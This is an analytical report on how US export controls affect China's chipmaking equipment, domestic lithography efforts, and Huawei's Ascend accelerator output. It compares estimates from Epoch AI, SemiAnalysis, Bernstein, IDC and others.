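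If losing all foreign servicing disabled 10% of China's remaining DUV machines each year, half of the 340 would be out of action after six and a half years. Replacing the first year's losses would take 34 new machines, but Aishengna plans to make only 20 in 2027. At 20% a year, half would be out of action in about three years. Both rates are hypothetical. The true rate would depend on how many spare parts the factories had stored and how much repair work their own engineers could do.

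Chinese companies have already developed some replacement parts for foreign chipmaking equipment. After the 2023 restrictions kept Lam's Chinese customers from getting some equipment serviced, Naura developed its own electrostatic chucks, the devices that hold a wafer in place, to replace worn ones in Lam machines. Old machines are another source of parts, and auction houses in China were selling used ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

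Chinese engineers could also learn a good deal from a full ban on servicing. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. This is one anonymous expert's guess, but a plausible one. Taking machines apart would reduce chip output, because China has no spare capacity in advanced lithography.

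### Why the localisation rates disagree

Estimates of how much of its chipmaking equipment China buys from domestic suppliers vary widely, partly because analysts count different things. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports Bernstein's estimates for 2026 and 2028 in *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

| Who made the estimate | Year | Chinese share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
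| CSIS equipment study | 2023 | 9.6% | Value of equipment bought by customers operating in China |
| Bernstein | 2021 | Under 10% | Sales of chipmaking tools in China |
| Bernstein | 2023 | 15% | China's domestic equipment market |
| Bernstein | 2026 | 28% | China's market for wafer-making equipment |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2028 | 52% | China's market for wafer-making equipment |
| CSIS localisation essay | Before the controls | 10–15% | China's domestic equipment market |
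| CSIS localisation essay | 2024 to 2025 | 25%, rising to 35% | China's domestic equipment market |

Customers "operating in China" include foreign companies with factories there. These companies have less reason than SMIC to choose Chinese tools, which may be why the CSIS equipment study's figure for 2023 is lower than Bernstein's. Allen doesn't choose between the two figures, but he thinks that, whichever is right, Chinese toolmakers were selling almost entirely for older nodes.

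The localisation essay's 35% for 2025 is harder to accept. Bernstein's figure for 2026 is only 28%, so either the two define the market differently or one of them is wrong. The essay does not explain how its figure was calculated. Another circulating figure, 13.6% for 2024, fits a gradual rise from 9.6% in 2023 but is just over half the essay's 25% for 2024. Bernstein's numbers are the safest guide to the trend because they come from one firm, although its market definition may also have changed between reports.

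Stockpiling distorts all these rates. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell 10 units in a year when chipmakers buy 90 abroad, which makes the localisation rate 10%. Two years later, the chipmakers have large stockpiles and buy only 50 abroad, while Chinese toolmakers sell 15. The rate has more than doubled, to 23%, but Chinese sales have grown by only half. This may explain some of the increase since 2024, because foreign purchases were at or near their peak that year.

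By Bernstein's figures, the Chinese share rose by a little over 4 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2026. To reach 52% in 2028, it would have to rise by 12 points a year, which could happen if foreign purchases collapse or Beijing forces chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. Even at 52%, China could still depend on ASML for nearly all of its advanced lithography, because a high share in etching and cleaning can offset a very low one in lithography.

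### Beijing's rule for new factories

Beijing already requires chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a factory to show that at least half their equipment will be Chinese, three people told Reuters in December 2025. The government has not published the rule, but officials usually reject applications that fall short. One of the three said officials would prefer a much higher share and eventually want 100%. TrendForce's analysts separately describe a minimum share of domestic tools as a condition for construction permits, which makes the Reuters report more credible.

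Chinese chipmakers have to follow the rule even where they could legally buy better foreign machines. Some of the recent growth in Chinese tool sales therefore comes from an order by Beijing, and the export controls caused that growth only if they led Beijing to give the order, which they probably helped to do. A former Naura employee told Reuters that factories such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and gave Chinese toolmakers little chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. But the 2015 roadmap already had a 50% target for older nodes, so the rule enforces a goal that China had set and missed before the controls.

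Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese tools are not yet available for every step. The rule therefore has the least effect on the lines that make AI chips. But one source credited the rule with speeding up Naura's progress in etching, and experience from older nodes may carry over to more advanced ones.

Orders for domestic lithography equipment also reached a record in 2025, when state-affiliated bodies placed 421 orders worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was worth about 2 million yuan ($290,000), which is far too little for an advanced lithography machine, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

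### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's most ambitious replacement project is to build its own EUV lithography machine, which it has never been able to buy from abroad. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's technology, according to two people familiar with the project. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

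An EUV machine produces light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma. Mirrors focus the light, because ordinary lenses would absorb it. The mirrors are the Chinese prototype's main weakness. ASML buys its optics from Carl Zeiss of Germany, which takes months to produce a mirror, and Chinese researchers have struggled to get anything comparable. They also failed to make the prototype as small as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor.

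Many of the machine's parts are foreign. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon of Japan. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts of EUV and DUV machines, and they receive bonuses when they succeed. A laboratory can collect enough parts for one machine through salvage and second-hand purchases, but a company making 20 a year would need a regular supplier for each part.

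Before a prototype machine can be used in factories, it must print a working chip, then print good chips consistently, then do so fast enough to pay for itself, and its maker must then build many copies. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and some helped develop it at ASML. If they took half as long as ASML did, they would produce commercial chips in about 2034.

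The power of the light source limits how many wafers an EUV machine can print in an hour. At a trade fair in Shanghai in 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, so the claimed output is around 6% of ASML's then. The real gap is probably wider because, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, the company appears to have measured its output at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it further along, after some light has been lost. Langdao Silex did not switch the device on at the fair, and it expects to need three to five more years before it can sell one.

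Jo reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. This need not contradict the 2030 target, which is for the prototype to produce working chips, not for a machine that a factory would buy. Some of the experts suspect that Chinese companies publicise prototypes to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. That suspicion applies less to the Shenzhen project, which was secret. Reuters' sources said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Because these sources know the project, their account is better evidence of the denial effect than a claim by an American official would be.

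### How the design of a control changes its effect

A control is more likely to backfire when it covers tools that Chinese companies can replace. Chinese companies already supply 40 to 50% of their home market in etching and cleaning machines, and a wide ban on those machines would give them the rest. The case for a wide ban is stronger for immersion DUV machines, because Aishengna is only starting production, but it will weaken if Aishengna's machines work.

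Narrow controls leave more business to foreign toolmakers but are easy to evade. Many machines can make chips at both older and advanced nodes, and Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably using uncontrolled machines of this kind on their advanced lines. SMIC uses the same kind of DUV machine for mature chips and for Huawei's accelerators. Controls limited to machines used only for advanced chips will miss most of the equipment used to make those chips.

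Wide controls cause harm outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Hindustan Times also argues that sales to China pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Allen disagrees, citing ASML's finance chief, Dassen, who told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If so, most of the machines that China could not buy would go to factories elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for advanced chips, which several countries want to make, than for mature ones, where fear of Chinese overcapacity has discouraged other investors.

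Controls on toolmakers' parts directly affect how fast Chinese equipment replaces foreign equipment. If Washington bans only finished machines, Chinese toolmakers gain customers and can still buy foreign parts, as they could before October 2022. A ban on parts removes some of that advantage, but it creates the same opportunity for Chinese parts makers. The Nikon and Canon components in Shenzhen show that parts still get through such a ban. These parts are less useful to a company in mass production, which needs too many to rely on auctions and middlemen.

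Gaps between allied rules have helped China more than they have helped American companies. Where only Washington restricts a machine, a Dutch or Japanese company may sell China a similar one, so China loses little but has the same reason to build its own. American toolmakers also learned to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Allen calculated that the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times total American exports of such equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times by 2024, so by then most of what these companies sold to China came from factories in other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now ask suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

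Long notice gives buyers time to stockpile. American officials have said since 2022 that they would update the controls every year, which has given Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy early. An immediate ban would prevent this, but the United States cannot easily surprise China with a rule it must first negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan. Acting alone avoids that delay but opens the gaps just described.

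### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to close those gaps with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. The Senate version gives Washington 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy fails and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department must restrict certain machines made by foreign companies. The bill explicitly covers immersion DUV machines.

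If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the restrictions could start as late as August 2027, about sixteen months after its introduction. ASML could make about 87 machines in the last eight of those months, at the rate of 130 a year that James gives. If China bought a fifth of them, it would get 17, almost as many as Aishengna hopes to make in all of 2027. China's actual share could well be higher, because its factories have a strong reason to order early and cannot buy EUV machines instead.

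The Dutch government and ASML both oppose the bill. Dassen said in October that it would speed up China's development of competing technology. On an earnings call that month, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, agreed that losing access would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation," but said they would still have a very long way to go. ASML has an interest in telling politicians that a ban would create a rival and in telling investors that no rival is near. Both statements may still be true. If so, the bill would immediately give China more reason to develop its own lithography machines, but China would be short of them for years before it had a good substitute.

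The bill has advanced quickly since the summer. By July the Senate had added it to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, and Beijing had protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed the measures, but the White House had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

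The Senate version required officials to refuse licences for servicing restricted machines at designated Chinese factories. Negotiators softened this provision, so ASML and other toolmakers will need American permission for the work but will not face an outright ban. Washington could therefore let the 340 DUV machines keep running and threaten to withdraw permission later. Knowing this, Chinese chipmakers would have good reason to store parts and train their own repair staff while ASML's technicians were still allowed in.

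## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make, and from whose parts

SMIC uses stockpiled lithography machines to make logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which also need memory and packaging. Huawei has filled several gaps in Chinese production with finished parts from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and many of the logic dies used in 2025 were foreign, so this growth supports the backfire argument much less strongly than it would if Chinese factories had made every part.

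### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the older 910B has one. Huawei obtained many of these dies from TSMC through shell companies. According to Epoch AI, one of these companies, Sophgo, bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers for Huawei in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, well above the two million in earlier reports.

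That stock was large enough to supply every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those units contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies.

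SMIC did make some of the dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies, but it covered only the samples that someone bought. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies. That would explain why the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, was to have less computing power than the 910C, since Huawei would have had to settle for a weaker design once it relied on SMIC. Patel and colleagues credit SMIC with a larger role, but they too say that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. In September 2025 they expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

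Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, which belongs to the 7-nanometre class. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which they call a conservative estimate. Only a small part of that capacity went to Ascends, because phone processors are smaller, yield better and earn more. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, but SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips when Patel and colleagues wrote.

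### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example using Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of the Kirins work, D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

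The same formula shows how much Huawei gained by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of 665 in the 910C. The table applies Epoch AI's assumed defect density to all three designs on a standard 300-millimetre wafer and allows for the partial dies lost at the wafer's edge.

| Die | Area in square millimetres | Share that work | Whole dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
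|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |

A wafer would therefore yield enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 has about two-thirds of the computing power of a 910C, so the smaller design yields more than twice as much computing power per wafer. The 950's advantage may be smaller in practice because a newer process such as N+3 usually starts with more defects, but chipmakers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

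These figures also suggest that SMIC isn't holding Huawei back. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth are lost in packaging, that takes about 2.7 million working dies, or 4,500 wafers a month at the yields in the table. Even with twice as many defects, Huawei would need about 12,500 wafers a month, roughly a fifth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues similarly concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

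Chinese executives nevertheless describe a general shortage. Huawei's chairman, Xu, said around the start of October 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even inside China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, and Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* described SMIC's factories as close to full. Neither man said whether Ascend production was short of logic dies or memory. Most of SMIC's factories make older chips, so high utilisation there is weak evidence of a shortage at 7 nanometres. Still, any spare capacity at SMIC would not automatically go to Huawei, because other Chinese chip designers want the same lines.

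### Memory from Samsung and from smugglers

A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, and in 2025 those stacks came from South Korea. Patel and colleagues explain that Samsung had failed to win orders from the leading Western accelerator designers, so it sold its HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Washington announced its HBM control on 2 December 2024, with full compliance required by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month, enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses. The notice period thus let Huawei obtain roughly as much memory as it used in all of 2025.

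Samsung supplied 11.4 million memory stacks in all, and other sources brought the Chinese total to 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. The Ascends made in late 2024 and 2025 contained about 6.1 million stacks, but with a fifth of packages failing, Huawei would have used 7.6 million. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

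Small changes in the assumptions can change this result substantially. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would support only about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use the whole stockpile in 2026, although a company facing a shortage might prefer to keep some in reserve.

Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Patel and colleagues accuse two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of sending HBM to China attached to chips that did not work. They thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it, but they did not rule out other routes. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled by assuming that any unusual rise in the two companies' monthly revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, and that 80% of this memory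 went to Huawei. A distributor's revenue can rise for many other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

On this estimate, Huawei used smuggled memory in 910Cs in 2025, which left enough stockpiled memory for about 150,000 more chips in 2026. Smuggled memory would support another 80,000 chips that year. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory in those 80,000 chips would cost only about $115 million, a small sum for Huawei, and there would be little of it for customs officers to find.

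### Memory from CXMT

CXMT makes large amounts of ordinary memory but very little HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to be processing about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, only 5,000 of those wafers go to HBM. CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, and stacking the dies adds steps that can ruin an otherwise good product.

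In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's HBM production grows to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 75% of the output going to Huawei. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, adds a tenth of CXMT's contribution. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate reached in December rather than the average for the year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these two timing assumptions cut the estimated number of Ascends with Chinese HBM by three-quarters, to about 240,000.

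Even that may be too high. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers, but only 20 to 30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. XMC had been building an HBM line since early 2024 without any confirmed production. CXMT has also given Huawei samples of the older HBM3, which Epoch AI thinks would be good enough for the Ascend 950DT. The two accounts would be compatible if CXMT had quietly begun to make HBM3 in quantity, but nobody has shown that it has. The Tom's Hardware report relies heavily on anonymous sources for HBM, and Huawei does not reveal who makes its memory.

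Sources disagree on whether Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR with memory called HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT with HiZQ 2.0, and it describes both as HBM of its own design. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* accordingly lists the 950PR as an HBM chip. Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, for two reasons. Huawei specifies its bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes a second, which is half that of the 910C. And in a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs thousands of very short wires. The picture may not be genuine.

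Huawei is also designing more ambitious memory. According to the Russian-language article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), it plans to present a stack with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as HBM4's, at a conference in 2027. Making the stack would involve bonding whole wafers directly to one another, which requires very precise alignment and could lower yields. So far only the conference programme describes the design, and Huawei would still need a factory able to make it.

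Chinese memory also depends on foreign technology. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it. They add that CXMT could still buy Japanese machines for making the vertical connections through a memory stack. With Chinese HBM, Huawei no longer needs Samsung, but for now CXMT still depends on foreign toolmakers, just as SMIC depends on ASML's lithography machines.

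### Packaging, switches and server processors

Packaging is the step at which China depends least on foreign companies. Epoch AI notes that foreign chipmakers have sent assembly work to the Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and that these firms have learned to do it at scale. They still lose more chips than the best foreign packagers, according to Patel and colleagues. Each failure can waste two good logic dies and up to eight stacks of scarce memory. If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei threw away about 1.5 million HBM stacks in late 2024 and 2025, enough for 190,000 more 910Cs. Better packaging would therefore let Huawei make more chips from the same stock of foreign memory.

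Many of the machines used for advanced packaging are foreign, but the export controls don't cover most of them. Besi, a Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, got about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Chinese firms may be stockpiling these machines too.

Huawei connects hundreds of Ascends into one system, which also needs network switches and ordinary processors to manage the work. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making both for Huawei in 2025, again through shell companies, and that the processors used its 5-nanometre technology. If they are right, counting the parts inside an Ascend understates what Huawei gets from Taiwan, and SMIC has more advanced capacity left for making Ascends. Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi also free up SMIC's capacity when they legally order their processors from TSMC.

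### How the 2026 total adds up

Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on the available memory, which it considers the scarcest part. It matches each source of memory to the chip that can use it. For example, the old Samsung stacks do not fit the 950DT, so they must go into 910Cs. The table also gives each group's computing power in H100e. A 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as an H100, while a 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e.

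| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total, which differs slightly because of rounding, is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6%. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, or 1.4% when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of work.

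Some reports rate Huawei's new chip more highly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but that ranking probably compares the 950PR's speed on 4-bit numbers with the other chips' speed on 8-bit ones. The 950PR performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about as many as the H100 performs in 8-bit form, and the H100 cannot calculate in 4-bit form. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers without degrading their model's answers do get more from the 950PR than its H100e rating implies.

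Half of the 2026 total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. Epoch AI is somewhat reassured by a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in total. But both figures describe Huawei's intentions, so their agreement is a weaker check than it seems.

IDC, a market research firm, counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan, who saw its report in October (*Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. Its shipments rose similarly steeply in 2025, from a little over 300,000 in the first half to about 500,000 in the second, and the same pattern would bring the 2026 total close to 1.5 million. Whether Huawei can repeat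 that rise depends heavily on the 950DT, which it scheduled for the last quarter and which needs HBM that CXMT may not be able to supply.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to more than 800,000 chips. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department gave the low figure in June 2025 for all of China's AI chips, and that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The table also lists the later estimates, including one from DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* for high-end chips.

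| Source | Date of estimate | Huawei's output in 2025 | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese firms) | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
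| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | – | Over 1.06 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC (shipments in China) | 2026 | 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half |

IDC's count for 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, almost exactly matches the estimate Patel and colleagues made partway through the year. The Commerce Department's figure was therefore much too low, unless it counted only chips made entirely from Chinese parts. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure at the time, arguing that SMIC could make far more dies than it implied. American officials also had a reason to prefer a low figure, since they were defending controls meant to limit Huawei's output.

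McGuire meant his high case to be implausibly generous to Huawei, yet it came closest to what happened in 2025. The error barely affects his conclusion, because even the high case puts the computing power Huawei produces at only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Nvidia makes far more chips, and each is far more powerful. McGuire also says SemiAnalysis predicted 200,000 to 300,000 finished Ascends in 2025. That doesn't match what Patel and colleagues wrote, which was a similar range for the number of chips CXMT's memory could support in 2026.

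For 2026, analysts disagree mainly about memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and that every chip would need HBM. They expected CXMT to supply about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI found more foreign memory left over. It also had another year of information, so it could count a chip that probably doesn't use HBM.

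### Accelerators from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others

Other Chinese companies also make many accelerators, though most of the chips are weak. According to IDC figures reported by The Decoder, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000 in 2025. Cambricon shipped 116,000, as did Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin. Chinese companies together shipped 1.65 million, about twice Huawei's number. In the first half of 2026, T-Head's share was about 140,000 units, Cambricon's 100,000, Kunlunxin's 80,000 and Hygon's 60,000, calculated from Baptista and Pan's account.

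ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts the chips that each company has sold to date into H100e.

| Company | Chips sold to date | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910B and 910C) | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |

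With several smaller firms included, the Chinese total is about 904,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. If Huawei makes 80% of Chinese output in 2026, as Epoch AI assumes, the whole industry will produce about 1.1 million H100e that year, just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

Unit counts can therefore mislead even when they are accurate. Six or seven T-Head chips provide about as much computing power as one H100, but IDC counts them as six or seven accelerators. DIGITIMES avoids part of the problem by counting only high-end chips. It expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million of these in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total for all Chinese accelerators.

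The smaller companies also compete with Huawei for parts. In Epoch AI's model, they get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Any memory Huawei gets from CXMT raises Huawei's output but may lower Cambricon's, so some of Huawei's growth may not add to China's total compute.

### What the parts imply for the backfire argument

The growth in Ascend output through 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese suppliers had replaced foreign ones. Shipments rose by about 300,000 in a year, but the TSMC dies could have covered all of them and the HBM was foreign. Huawei was using parts it had bought before a ban or obtained in breach of one, so those years, like the early years of the equipment controls, are a poor guide to what happens when foreign supplies run out.

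The figures for 2026 give the backfire argument more support. Epoch AI estimates that the number of Ascends with foreign memory falls from about 800,000 to 510,000, while the number with Chinese memory rises from almost none to 990,000. Chips with Chinese memory account for all the net growth in units. Those with foreign memory still make up a third of the total and provide about 43% of the computing power, because they include the 910C, the most powerful of the chips. If CXMT fails to deliver HBM in volume this year, about 750,000 chips would have Chinese memory, nearly all of them 950PRs.

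Huawei could not get enough HBM, so it designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole question at once. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth because the chip does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches from memory. The model then produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to reread much of the data in memory for each one. Huawei saved its HBM for the 950DT, which suits this second stage.

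Patel and colleagues dismissed this route in 2025, writing that slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models at scale and that China would have no domestic accelerator industry without foreign HBM. They also predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in the first half of 2026. Leftover foreign memory accounted for some of the increase, but the 950PR had been in mass production since the first quarter. The forecast was wrong partly because it assumed the chip's design would not change. Forecasts that calculate output from the supply of a scarce part, based on current designs, will tend to underestimate what a capable company can make without that part.

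The 950PR is also worse than the 910C it replaced, with half the memory bandwidth and about two-thirds of the computing power, and buyers who want to run whole models efficiently need other chips alongside it. If Huawei had been free to buy Samsung's memory, it would have had little reason to build half its output this way. The chip is therefore evidence that the controls both led Huawei to find a Chinese supplier (the incentive effect) and left its customers with less computing power per accelerator (the denial effect).

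Patel and colleagues also estimated that China could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to pair with all its most advanced logic capacity. That is an upper limit, because SMIC would have had to give up making phone processors and other customers' chips. The estimate also lifts only the controls on HBM, so Washington would still have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Without any controls, Huawei could have bought from both Samsung and TSMC, but it would have had to persuade Chinese companies to choose an Ascend over an H100 or something better.

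## What Chinese buyers do when American chips are barred or offered

Chinese companies used to choose Nvidia over Huawei when they could buy from either. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the October 2023 rule and Huawei had 6%, according to estimates in Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, puts its earlier share at 95%, and in spring 2026 he said it had "dropped to zero." This shift is the best evidence for the backfire argument, since the controls gave Huawei customers it had not been able to win. But Washington has since let Nvidia offer China some chips again, and when Chinese companies tried to buy them, Beijing stopped most of the purchases.

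### Nvidia's share and Huawei's sales

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market held up at first because the company could still sell slower chips there, designed to stay within the American limits. Bernstein put the share at 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). For 2025, Bernstein estimated about 40% each for Nvidia and Huawei, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives IDC's count for the first half of 2026.

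| Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | 90% | 6% | Silicon UK |
| 2024 | 66% | – | Bernstein |
| 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC |
| Whole of 2026, forecast | About 8% | About 50% | Bernstein |

Bernstein and IDC evidently measure different things. IDC counts chips however powerful they are, and by its count Chinese chipmakers together had only 41% of the market in 2025, with Huawei holding about half of that.

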